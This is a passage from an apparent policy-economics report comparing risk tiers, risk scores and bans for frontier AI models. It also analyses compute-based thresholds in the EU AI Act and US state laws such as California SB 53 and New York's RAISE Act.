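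| Three tiers | s = 2 (correct) | 0.84 |
| Same duty for every model | Nothing | 1.00 |
| Score | No error | 4.00 |
| Three tiers | No error | 1.33 |
| Score | s = 0.5 | 2.60 |
| Three tiers | s = 0.5 | 1.16 |
| Score with a minimum and maximum duty | s = 0.5 | 1.09 |

Every overconfident design does worse than a uniform duty, but tiers do much less damage than an unlimited score. This is probably the best statistical argument for tiers, since testers often don't know how large their errors are. But the last row weakens it. Tiers help because a wild estimate can't push a model's duty above that of the top tier, and a score with a maximum duty gives the same protection without dividing models into tiers. A regulator that distrusts its own error estimates therefore has a good reason to limit the range of duties, but less reason to use tiers.

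### The costs of detail and the costs of a line

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the standard economic account of how detailed a law should be. A more detailed law takes more work to write, understand and enforce, but it can treat more harmful activities more strictly than less harmful ones. He warns against aiming only to minimise this work, because the laws that require the least would permit everything or set one speed limit for every road. Detail is most valuable when harm varies widely and information is easy to get. The harm from frontier AI may well vary widely, but information about it is hard to get.

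Audits are a large part of that expense. Kaplow distinguishes two cases. In the first, detailed rules are expensive mainly for the people who have to obey them. Complicated rules for routing hazardous cargo may still be worthwhile, because drivers who never carry such cargo can ignore them. In the second, people know the details of their own conduct, but the state has to pay to find them out. The state can't tell in advance where the detail will change anyone's behaviour, so it may pay for a lot of useless precision. Frontier AI looks more like the second case, because a developer knows much more about its model than the regulator does, although neither knows the probability of catastrophe.

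The regulator could ask developers to report their own scores. Kaplow considers self-reporting efficient when regulated parties can learn the facts much more cheaply than the government can. But he adds that a finer scale leads some of them to gather information only to work out how best to report their conduct. In AI, a developer might pay for a study that lowers its model's score without making the model safer.

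Tiers can reduce the testing an audit requires because testers can stop once a model is clearly above or below a threshold. With a fine scale, someone would have had to choose among METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Disputes also add to the cost of a fine scale. Kaplow points out that parties may spend too much on arguing their cases, because what they gain from a favourable result can exceed what society gains from a more accurate one. He also cites work by Spier on how a more precise rule can make the outcome depend on facts that only one side knows, which makes a settlement less likely.

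In the worked example, tiers concentrate disputes on a few developers but only modestly reduce the total amount at stake. With s = 0.5, suppose a developer can argue its estimate down by 0.1. Under the corrected score, this reduces its duty by 0.08. Under three tiers, only about 6 developers in 100 are close enough above a line to benefit, but each of them reduces its duty by 1.09, so the average reduction across all developers is about 0.065. Having fewer disputes still saves money if each one needs a hearing and expert witnesses.

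A risk score also gives companies more to lobby over. Someone has to decide how much weight cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks each get in the score, and a company can lobby over every weight. A tier law has fewer numbers to lobby over, though moving a single threshold may be worth more to a company whose model is just above it.

A risk score can also create false confidence. A published risk of 3.2 in 1,000 looks like a measurement even if another team of experts would have estimated 0.1 or 50 in 1,000, and officials who forget this will trust the number too much. A tier label doesn't look as exact, but it hides error in a different way, because a model that barely entered the top tier gets the same label as one far above the threshold.

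A drawback of tiers is that duties jump at the line between them. If a model's true risk is right at the line, a small random error decides its tier, so two identical models can get very different duties. Under a score, the same error changes the duties only slightly. The losses in the tables already include the harm from misplaced models, but not the effects of what developers do to avoid the jump.

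Kaplow describes a similar jump in negligence law. Someone who takes slightly too little care may owe the full damages, but would owe nothing if they had taken slightly more. People who are unsure where courts will draw the line may take excessive care to avoid liability, and defensive medicine may be an example. Great uncertainty can also lead to too little care. Kaplow cites a 1989 analysis by Kahan, in which the problem disappears if careless people pay only for the extra harm their carelessness caused. A tier law could do the equivalent by making the steps between tiers smaller or phasing in duties around each line, which would make it more like a score.

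All of these costs depend on how accurately the regulator can classify models. Kaplow observes that if officials assign cases to legal categories largely at random, the result is much the same as if the law didn't have those categories. Likewise, in the worked example, every advantage of the finer scale disappears as R approaches zero, but the regulator still has to pay for the scale.

### How much detail is worth buying

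When detail costs money, it can be best not to collect it. *Coarse Screening* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a seller has one item and only the buyer knows what it is worth to them. The buyer reports a value, and the seller can then pay to investigate the report before deciding whether to hand over the item and how much to charge. The best investigation never needs more than three possible results for each report, however many kinds of buyer there are. Sun and Zhang note that automated lending systems, which approve, refer or decline an application, fit this pattern.

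The limit of three applies to the results of investigating one report, not to the number of classes into which the seller should sort all buyers. In general, the limit is the number of independent decisions that the investigation can change, plus one. Here the seller makes two decisions, whether to sell and what to charge. If the seller also chooses the quality of the item, the limit rises to four. If a supervisor decides only whether to punish a worker, two results are enough, as Georgiadis and Szentes showed in 2020.

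A graph of the seller's gain against the strength of the evidence that the buyer has misreported consists of straight segments, with a bend wherever the evidence becomes strong enough to flip one of the decisions. Two results on the same segment lead to the same decisions, so the seller would waste money telling them apart. With two decisions, the graph has two bends and three segments, and the seller needs at most one result on each segment.

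The limit of three results depends on several assumptions. The seller wants the most revenue, and the cost of information is strictly convex (roughly, each further increase in the strength of the evidence costs more than the last). Payments can't be negative or exceed a fixed maximum. Without those limits on payments, the rule on who gets the item would determine the price, leaving one decision and two results. Three is only an upper limit, and when Sun and Zhang numerically solved a version with 80 kinds of buyer, the best investigation never used more than two results.

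The formula applies most easily to AI regulation when the regulator's decisions are all-or-nothing. If a regulator decides only whether a developer may release a model, a pass-or-fail test may be enough. If it also decides whether to require a permanent outside monitor, a third result could be useful, such as "release with a monitor".

When a regulator sets the number of testing hours, however, the best duty in the worked example changes a little with every change in the evidence, so the graph has no straight segments and the formula sets no limit on useful detail. The seller can also choose any price in a range, but the seller's gain rises or falls in proportion to the price, so the best price is always at one end of the range. Whether coarse information is enough therefore depends on whether the best choice changes gradually with the evidence.

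The seller's aim also differs from a regulator's. When the seller would have served every buyer anyway, investigating raises the seller's revenue but lowers the total benefit to the seller and buyers. The paper therefore does not prove that three tiers are best for society.

Its result about where to investigate may be more useful. The seller spends the most on investigating cases where it is nearly indifferent between selling and not selling, and nothing on clear cases. A regulator could likewise run a cheap test on every model and save the long human trials and expensive cyber exercises for models that score near a threshold.

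### Rules and standards

The choice between tiers and scores is easy to confuse with an older debate among legal scholars about rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. The content of a rule is decided before anyone acts. A rule might, for example, list the substances that nobody may release into the water. Much of a standard's content is decided afterwards. A standard might forbid the release of "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide which ones those were. Either kind of law can be coarse or fine.

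| | Content settled in advance | Content settled case by case |
|---|---|---|
| A few classes | A yearly audit for every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | A ban on models that pose an "unreasonable" risk |
| A fine scale | 100 hours of testing for each 1 in 1,000 of risk, estimated by a published method | Safeguards "in proportion to" each model's risk |

Rules can make finer distinctions than standards, though people often assume the opposite. A standard lets a judge consider everything, but Kaplow argues that no judge has the time. Tax codes and many safety regulations make far more distinctions than a jury would if asked an open-ended question about the right tax or precaution. A law that tells developers to take "proportionate" precautions could therefore be cruder in practice than a tier law with four carefully written lists.

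Rules take more work to write but less to follow and apply. They are worth writing when the same situation comes up often, because the government writes the rule once and everyone uses it many times. Kaplow's example is the disposal of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, since thousands of small businesses can't each commission a study of what is safe. When situations are rare and varied, a rule may never be worth the work of writing it in advance. Frontier AI is closer to the rare and varied kind, since there are few frontier models at any one time and each new one can bring abilities that the rule's writers didn't foresee.

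That is a reason to prefer standards, but there are also reasons to prefer rules. Developers can adjust to the details of a law only if they can predict them before they build a model. A standard can turn into a rule as courts set precedents, but Kaplow considers this a slow way to learn, because each case adds a single data point and a study could have answered the question sooner. Waiting for cases is especially risky if the first one might follow a catastrophe.

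Rules also do not have to be permanent. Kaplow notes that governments often revise tax and environmental rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends a procedure for changing both the measure and the number at which a duty begins.

Most of this analysis concerns penalties for past actions, and it changes when an official decides in advance what someone may do, as with a licence. Kaplow argues that the distinction between rules and standards may then hardly matter, since the decision comes before the activity in either case. Precision matters more, because the decision affects the activity directly as well as through people's incentives. An error can block a safe model or allow the release of a dangerous one. A regulator who can block models therefore has more reason to pay for accurate estimates near the cutoff than a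 regulator who only decides which developers must file reports.

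## Deciding whether to prohibit a band and where it begins

A ban makes sense when a model's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. The expected harm is p × H, where p is the probability that the model causes a catastrophe and H is the damage the catastrophe would do. If B is the benefit of releasing the model, the regulator should therefore prohibit it when p is greater than B/H.

In an invented example, a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would do $1,000 billion in damage, so the break-even risk is 1%. The testers estimate the risk at 0.3% and think the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. The model looks safe enough to permit, but the right decision depends on how far off the estimate could be.

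### How the spread of an estimate changes the decision

Errors in risk estimates tend to be multiplicative, so the true risk may be about as likely to be three times the estimate as a third of it. These errors don't cancel out, because tripling a risk of 0.3% adds 0.6 percentage points, while dividing it by three removes only 0.2. The rule should therefore use the mean of the possible risks, which is higher than the central estimate.

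If the risk follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and one standard deviation is a factor of k, the mean is the central estimate multiplied by exp((ln k)²/2). This multiplier is 1.8 if k is 3 and 14 if k is 10. But the risk is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and capping it there reduces the larger multiplier to about 10.

| One standard deviation of error | Central estimate | Mean risk | Expected harm | Decision |
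|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% | $3 billion | Permit |
| Factor of 3 | 0.3% | 0.55% | $5.5 billion | Permit |
| Factor of 10 | 0.3% | 3.1% | $31 billion | Prohibit |
| Factor of 32 | 0.3% | 9.1% | $91 billion | Prohibit |

The decision changes at a factor of about 4.7. The spread in the last row is roughly the same as that of the expert estimates in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

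The result is very sensitive to the tail of the distribution, where nobody has data. With an error factor of 10, the true risk has only a 6% chance of being above 10%, but that chance contributes 70% of the mean. If the testers could show that the risk was at most 3%, the mean would fall to 0.9% and the regulator should permit the model. Conversely, with an error factor of 3, adding a 1% chance that everyone has misunderstood the model and a catastrophe is certain raises the mean from 0.55% to about 1.5%, which is enough for a ban.

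This is a reason to be suspicious of the method, because it seems to let a regulator ban almost anything by claiming to know very little about it. But benefits can have a long tail too. If $10 billion is only the central estimate of the benefit, with the same tenfold error, the mean benefit is $142 billion and the regulator should permit the model in every row of the table. A regulator that considers the worst possible harms but only the most likely benefits will ban too much. There is still some reason to treat harms and benefits differently, since a ban often only delays a benefit, but society can't undo a catastrophe.

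The spread also determines where the band should begin. If the law compares the testers' central estimate with a fixed line, that line should be 0.55% for an error factor of 3 and about 0.08% for a factor of 10. A law that prohibits models with "a risk above 1%" leaves unclear whether the risk is the central estimate, the mean or a cautious upper limit. In this example, the choice among these matters more than most improvements in testing would.

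A ban also has to be better than the best milder rule. Suppose safeguards costing $1 billion would cut the risk by 90%. With tenfold error, the expected harm falls to $3.1 billion, and releasing the model with the safeguards brings a net benefit of $5.9 billion, compared with zero for prohibiting it. For a band, the regulator has to make this comparison across all its models, and a ban is easier to justify if no test or safeguard can separate the safer ones.

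### Which economic models support a ban

Martin Weitzman's 1974 model compares taxing each unit of a harmful activity with fixing its quantity. The regulator has to choose between them before it knows exactly how much the activity is worth to firms. Firms can adjust to what they know under a tax but not under a fixed quantity, though a tax may lead them to do much more of the activity than the regulator expected.

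Whether a tax or a fixed quantity works better depends on how quickly the harm from one more unit rises as the activity grows (h) and how quickly its value to firms falls (c). If both change linearly, the average loss from the tax is (h/c)² times that from the fixed quantity, so when h is twice c, it is four times as large. The reason, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) explain in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, is that when firms' marginal costs are fairly flat, a small error in the price causes a large error in the quantity. This favours a limit on AI development if danger rises sharply past some level of capability.

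But Weitzman's regulator needs to know a lot about both slopes, and it can use only simple tools. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang 2026) points out that Kaplow and Shavell argued in 2002 that a tax whose rate varies with the quantity can do better than a quantity limit. The model also supports a cap on an activity more directly than a ban, because the best cap is zero only if even the first unit does more harm than good.

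Kang drops both of Weitzman's assumptions. The regulator can use any schedule of prices, but it doesn't know which users cause the harm. It knows how much people want the product and the average harm per unit. It chooses the policy with the best result in the worst case, which is a ceiling on each user's quantity, with no tax below it. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the heaviest users, so only reducing their use is certain to help. If the regulator knows that the users who want the product most tend to do less harm per unit, the best policy is instead a flat tax equal to the average harm.

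This result can support a ban on a class when the activity is all-or-nothing. Kang analyzes this case for a beneficial product such as a vaccine, where the regulator should either require everyone to take it or not intervene. Reversing the argument for a harmful product gives a choice between a ban and no intervention. Suppose ten companies each want to train one very large model, the average harm is $1 billion per model, and the regulator can't tell which models are harmful. It should ban all ten if the models' total value is less than $10 billion. Allowing only the five most valuable doesn't help in the worst case, since those five may cause all the harm.

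This argument is weak when applied to AI because it assumes the regulator knows the average harm, which is the number experts disagree about most. It also assumes the regulator can't examine users individually. Tests that separate safe models from dangerous ones would weaken the case for banning the whole class.

Koh and Sanguanmoo study a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful. A firm develops it in steps that can't be undone. The firm learns more than the regulator along the way but is also more willing to take risks. The policy that does best in the worst case lets the firm experiment untaxed up to a hard limit, set where the regulator would stop based on its own information. The regulator raises or lowers the limit as it learns more.

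Below the limit, the firm's greater appetite for risk helps the regulator. If the firm learns something bad enough to make it stop, the more cautious regulator would have wanted to stop too. A subsidy would weaken this signal by paying the firm to continue. Above the limit, the danger is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a firm will continue if the chance that its technology is harmful is below 10%, but the regulator would accept only 2%. The chance starts at 8%, and a year without accidents reduces it to 5%. The firm is now more confident and continues, but the regulator would have stopped it. In their model, if the possible harm grows much faster than the possible benefit, any policy without a hard limit can lead to losses of any size.

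This supports a cap that the regulator can revise rather than a permanent ban on a class. The two would be the same only if the regulator had such poor information that it wouldn't allow even a first step. Koh and Sanguanmoo also warn that a limit can be set in the wrong place. Critics have called the limits on drug trials too strict and those on AI too lax.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator allows full release of a product if the expected harm is low. If it is high, the regulator has the developer test the product on a small group of users, then approves or withdraws it based on the results. Taxes and liability work less well in this model because developers are more optimistic than society. A developer who expects to do no damage isn't deterred by having to pay for damage. To correct for this, a tax would have to depend on the developer's private beliefs, and developers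 could lower it by pretending to be pessimistic. Liability also fails when the damage is more than the company can pay for, which would probably be true of the $1,000 billion catastrophe.

Small tests are attractive in this model because harm grows in proportion to the number of users, while the first few users provide a lot of information. To use invented numbers, 100 users might have a 10% chance of revealing the risk, 2,500 users a 50% chance, and 10,000 users a 100% chance. Some testing is then always worthwhile. Guerreiro and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's voluntary restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. But the reasoning doesn't apply to an AI model that a single user could use to cause a catastrophe, or to one that is already dangerous during training.

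If the developer can't reverse a release, the best policy in the model is to permit products whose expected benefit is at least as large as their expected harm and forbid the rest, which is the same rule as p > B/H. Publishing an AI model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible release. The developer could still run a closed test before publishing, but this special case leaves that option out. The economic case for a ban is therefore strongest when a release is irreversible and no smaller test can provide useful information.

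### Bans in force and in draft

The EU's AI Act already bans certain practices, but not classes of models. Article 5 forbids, among other things, using AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, for some kinds of social scoring, and to infer employees' emotions at work. These bans have applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

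A company can train a model of any size without breaching Article 5, while a small program that scores citizens may be illegal. A ban on a practice is easier to justify than a ban on a model. Regulators can often see the harm from a practice directly, and the ban blocks only one use of the technology. A ban on a model blocks all its uses to prevent a harm that may never have happened before.

Proposals for international treaties would go further and forbid training above a compute threshold. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare four proposals from 2025 that give numbers. Two are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The next paragraphs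 describe the other two.

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would forbid training with more than 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach in about a week. The draft would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Many of those models have open weights, so governments can't stop people from using them but may be able to stop large modifications.

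In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues prefer compute to capability tests as the trigger for a pause because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Koopmanschap and Barten list the paper's ban as starting at 10^25 FLOP, but the paper's discussion of thresholds mentions that number only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

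| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Monitoring or licensing from |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

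The proposed bans start at anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP of training compute. The lowest threshold would outlaw training runs that developers had already carried out many times, while the highest would allow models trained with up to a hundred times the compute of the AI Act's threshold.

A ban that starts at a lower threshold prevents more but is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that inspectors could find most undisguised facilities with at least about 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, mainly from satellite images of cooling equipment. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. At the speed the strictest draft assumes, a site with 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 11 days but would need about 30 years to reach 10^27. Inspectors might therefore miss a violation of the lowest ban, while a violation of the highest one would need a much larger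 site. If developers deliberately conceal a site, however, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that inspectors would miss even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### The cost of a mistaken ban

In the worked example with tenfold error, a ban was the right decision even though it would probably turn out to be a mistake. There is a 70% chance that the true risk is below 1%, in which case the ban holds back a model worth having. Averaged over all cases, this costs $5.4 billion. Permitting the model would be a mistake only 30% of the time, but the average cost would be $26 billion because the risk is sometimes far above 1%.

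Mistakenly banning a whole band does more harm than mistakenly banning one model, because it holds back every safe model in the band. Some developers may also leave the jurisdiction, taking the benefits and perhaps the risk with them.

A ban can also prevent the regulator from discovering that the ban was a mistake. In the example, the regulator prohibits the model because the estimate is so uncertain. If nobody may train or use models in the band, no new test results or usage records will reduce that uncertainty, so the reason for the ban will remain. The $5.4 billion is the most it would be worth paying to learn the true risk once the ban is in place, so a large research programme could be worthwhile.

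Supporters of a ban can reply that learning from releases has its own dangers. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommending gradual release as the best way to make AI safe. Their analysis of weak optimism shows how a developer can learn from each release and still go too far. Learning reduces the danger only if the regulator sees the evidence and can stop the next step.

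Bans also create pressure for exemptions. Article 5 of the AI Act lets employers use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and lets police use live facial recognition for some serious crimes. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Some exemptions are sensible, since a ban on a broad class will include cases where the benefit is unusually large. But the companies and agencies that want the most powerful models will lobby hardest for exemptions. In Kang's worst case, the keenest users cause all the harm, so exempting them would remove the ban's protection. Regulators should therefore grant exemptions based on evidence of low risk, and give little weight to how badly the applicant wants one.

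### Making a ban easier to correct

A buffer below the prohibited band can reduce mistakes. Developers in the buffer may continue under closer supervision. Three of the four treaty proposals start monitoring or licensing at a hundredth of the compute that triggers the ban. Inspectors therefore get a warning before anyone reaches the prohibited band, and developers are less likely to enter it by accident.

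If a ban is based on estimated risk, the size of its buffer can depend on the measurement error. To be 95% sure that a permitted model's true risk is below 1%, the regulator would need a central estimate below 0.16% with an error factor of 3, or below 0.02% with a factor of 10. Expected harm equals expected benefit at much higher central estimates, 0.55% and 0.08% respectively. Prohibiting every model above the lower thresholds would therefore block many whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm. For models between the two thresholds, the regulator could instead require extra testing, stronger safeguards or a licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because capability tests are imprecise. But a regulator that uses the mean risk has already allowed for measurement error, so an additional prohibited margin would count that error twice.

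Another remedy is to give the ban an expiry date, like the 90-day limit on suspensions in the original FRONTIER Act. A temporary ban can be worthwhile even for a model that passes the basic test. With an error factor of 3, releasing the example model immediately has an expected net benefit of $4.5 billion. If a year of study would reveal the true risk, the regulator could wait and then allow the release only if the risk was below 1%. That would raise the expected net benefit to $5.9 billion, before subtracting the cost of the delay.

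If waiting a year reduces that value by 5%, the pause is worthwhile as long as the study has at least about a 17% chance of settling the question. If waiting reduces it by more than about 23%, immediate release is better even if the study is certain to settle the question. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so the larger loss may be realistic for a single model, but it is less realistic for a technique or a class of models that would still be valuable a year later.

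A ban with an expiry date may lapse because officials are slow or the legislature is deadlocked. The law can reduce this danger by moving the banned models into the licensed buffer when the ban expires, rather than leaving them unregulated. Reviews may also need to make a ban stricter. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that better methods let developers build capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually allows more dangerous ones. They propose that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold. When a new model matches earlier performance with less compute, the panel could lower the threshold.

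The law should also let developers get a ban lifted by providing evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo point to the UK's financial regulator, which lets firms try new products under restrictions and then apply to have the restrictions removed. Drug regulators also let a company test a drug on more people as the results come in. In both systems, the company can't expand the use of its product further unless it convinces the regulator.

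For AI, the most useful evidence would rule out high risks. In the example with tenfold error, it would be enough for the developer to show that the true risk can't be above about 4%, even if the central estimate stayed at 0.3%. The developer could do this by showing that a necessary step towards the catastrophe is very unlikely, for example that attackers almost never get past the safeguards, even with expert help.

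It is easier for developers to show that a ban's threshold is too low when the ban covers deployment, because they can give testers the finished model. Under a ban on training, the model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from smaller models, or from a training run that the regulator allows at a secure site and can stop partway through. A treaty that bans training without allowing such runs would leave developers very little way to show that the threshold is too low.

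## Drawing the lines by training compute

Lawmakers like training compute because a developer can count it before there is a finished model to test. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, and that governments can restrict who gets the chips. A small firm is also unlikely to cross a 10^25 FLOP line by accident, because the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run that size at tens of millions of euros.

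Training compute is simple to calculate. For example, if a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations per second and is busy 40% of the time, the total is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer knew only that the chips were busy between 30% and 50% of the time, the total would be between 2.3 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That range spans less than a factor of two, whereas the middle half of the expert estimates of extreme AI risk spanned a factor of 100.

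But the most important error comes from using compute to estimate risk, and counting compute more accurately doesn't reduce it. In the earlier worked example, the value of a measure depended on R, the share of its variation that reflects real differences in risk. If compute and risk had a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess, R would be 0.25. Duties based on a perfect count would then remove only a quarter of the loss from giving every model the same duty. The count also leaves out safeguards and access, so a model that anyone can download and alter can get the same number as one behind a closely monitored interface.

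Regulators are also less certain than developers about how much compute a training run used. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures reported by developers and have no independent way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they don't cover a developer's own machines, and no single company's records cover all of a run split among several.

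### The EU procedure

The EU draws two lines by training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

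The second line leads to a stricter tier, for models with "systemic risk". Under the law in force, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Crossing the line is therefore legal evidence of capability and shifts the burden of proof to the provider.

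A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the Act's recitals, under which providers are expected to know before training ends that they will cross it, because large runs take so much planning.

When notifying the Commission, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite its training compute. According to the FAQ, it can do so by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider can't gain time by filing a weak rebuttal.

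The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP for the stricter tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria, which start with the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model), the training data and the compute. The Commission also mentions test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

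The tier adds four main duties:

- testing the model, including with simulated attacks
- assessing and reducing systemic risks
- reporting serious incidents
- protecting the model and the computers it runs on from theft and misuse

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but they lose that exemption in this tier.

The duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. In one set, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring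 of models after release.

### The American lines

The American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. No model on the market had used that much training compute at the time. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, names xAI's Grok 3 as the first to reach it, in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, but state legislators kept the threshold.

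California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a training compute threshold with a test of company size. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes two sets of duties. Any developer that starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model, set up channels for whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review the framework every year, and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. These large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

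The revenue test separates developers by their ability to pay for compliance. It has little to do with how dangerous their models are, since a startup with rich investors and no sales could train the world's most capable model and still have only the lighter duties.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar compute threshold, a minimum compute cost of $100 million, and a provision covering distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost minimum and the distillation provision with California's language. Illinois SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House, match California's law.

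| Law | Status | Compute line | Further test | Duties for a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | None, but the provider can rebut the presumption | All systemic-risk duties, unless a rebuttal succeeds |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | 10^26 | California's language | None |
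| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | 10^26 | Matches California | None |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | 10^26 | Matches California | None |

The laws also differ slightly in which operations they count. California counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU counts only floating-point ones. On a literal reading, a model trained entirely with whole-number arithmetic would have no countable training compute in the EU.

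### One model under each law

Suppose the developer with 10,000 chips plans to sell its 3 × 10^25 FLOP model in the EU and the US. Training crosses the EU line a third of the way through, on day 30. But the developer knew this would happen when it settled its training plan, so its two weeks to notify the Commission probably started then.

A developer could argue that the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than its own. If the Commission rejects the argument on day 120, the extra duties will already have applied for 90 days, so the developer has to test the model and secure its computers while it waits for an answer.

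The developer has no duties for this model under the four American texts, because its training compute is only 30% of their threshold. That would be true even if the developer earned $10 billion a year.

If the developer makes the run four times as large, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, its EU duties stay the same. In California, the developer has the lighter duties if last year's revenue was $400 million and the heavier ones if it was $600 million. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can therefore need a full risk assessment in Europe but no report under the American laws.

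### How a fixed line ages

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide partly because researchers can define equal ability in different ways, such as predicting text equally well or getting the same score on a hard test.

Even the lowest estimate, a threefold gain each year, is a problem for a fixed line, because after two years developers would need only a ninth of the compute to reach the same abilities. A model that once took 9 × 10^25 FLOP would then take 10^25 and could stay just outside the EU's presumption. To keep covering models with the same abilities, the EU would have to lower its line to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. With a 60-fold gain each year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 3,600 in two years,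 and the EU would have to set the line below the one that normally defines a general-purpose model.

The tenfold gap between the EU and American lines equals about two years of progress at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast one. After that time, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25.

Developers also keep making their largest training runs larger. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, which is a factor of 16 in two years. A line meant to single out the most advanced models should therefore go up over time.

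| Purpose of the line | Assumed trend | Where a 10^25 line should be after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Catch the same abilities | Methods improve 3 times a year | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Catch the same abilities | Methods improve 60 times a year | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| Stay equally close to the largest runs | Frontier compute doubles every six months | 1.6 × 10^26 |

This explains how critics can call the same line both too low and too high. After two years at the slow rate, a model right at the line is as capable as one that used to take nine times the compute, but it is further behind the leaders than before. The gain in capability matters more if the law is mainly about help with biological weapons, while the wider gap matters more if the aim is to focus a small regulator on abilities nobody has seen before.

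The EU law gives reasons both to raise and to lower the compute threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but it also lists better algorithms as a reason to amend it, which favors lowering it.

A fixed line also covers more and more models. In 2024, the Commission wrote that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU line within months. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the American line of 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Somebody has to read the paperwork for each model, so a regulator with a fixed staff will have less time for the most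 dangerous ones.

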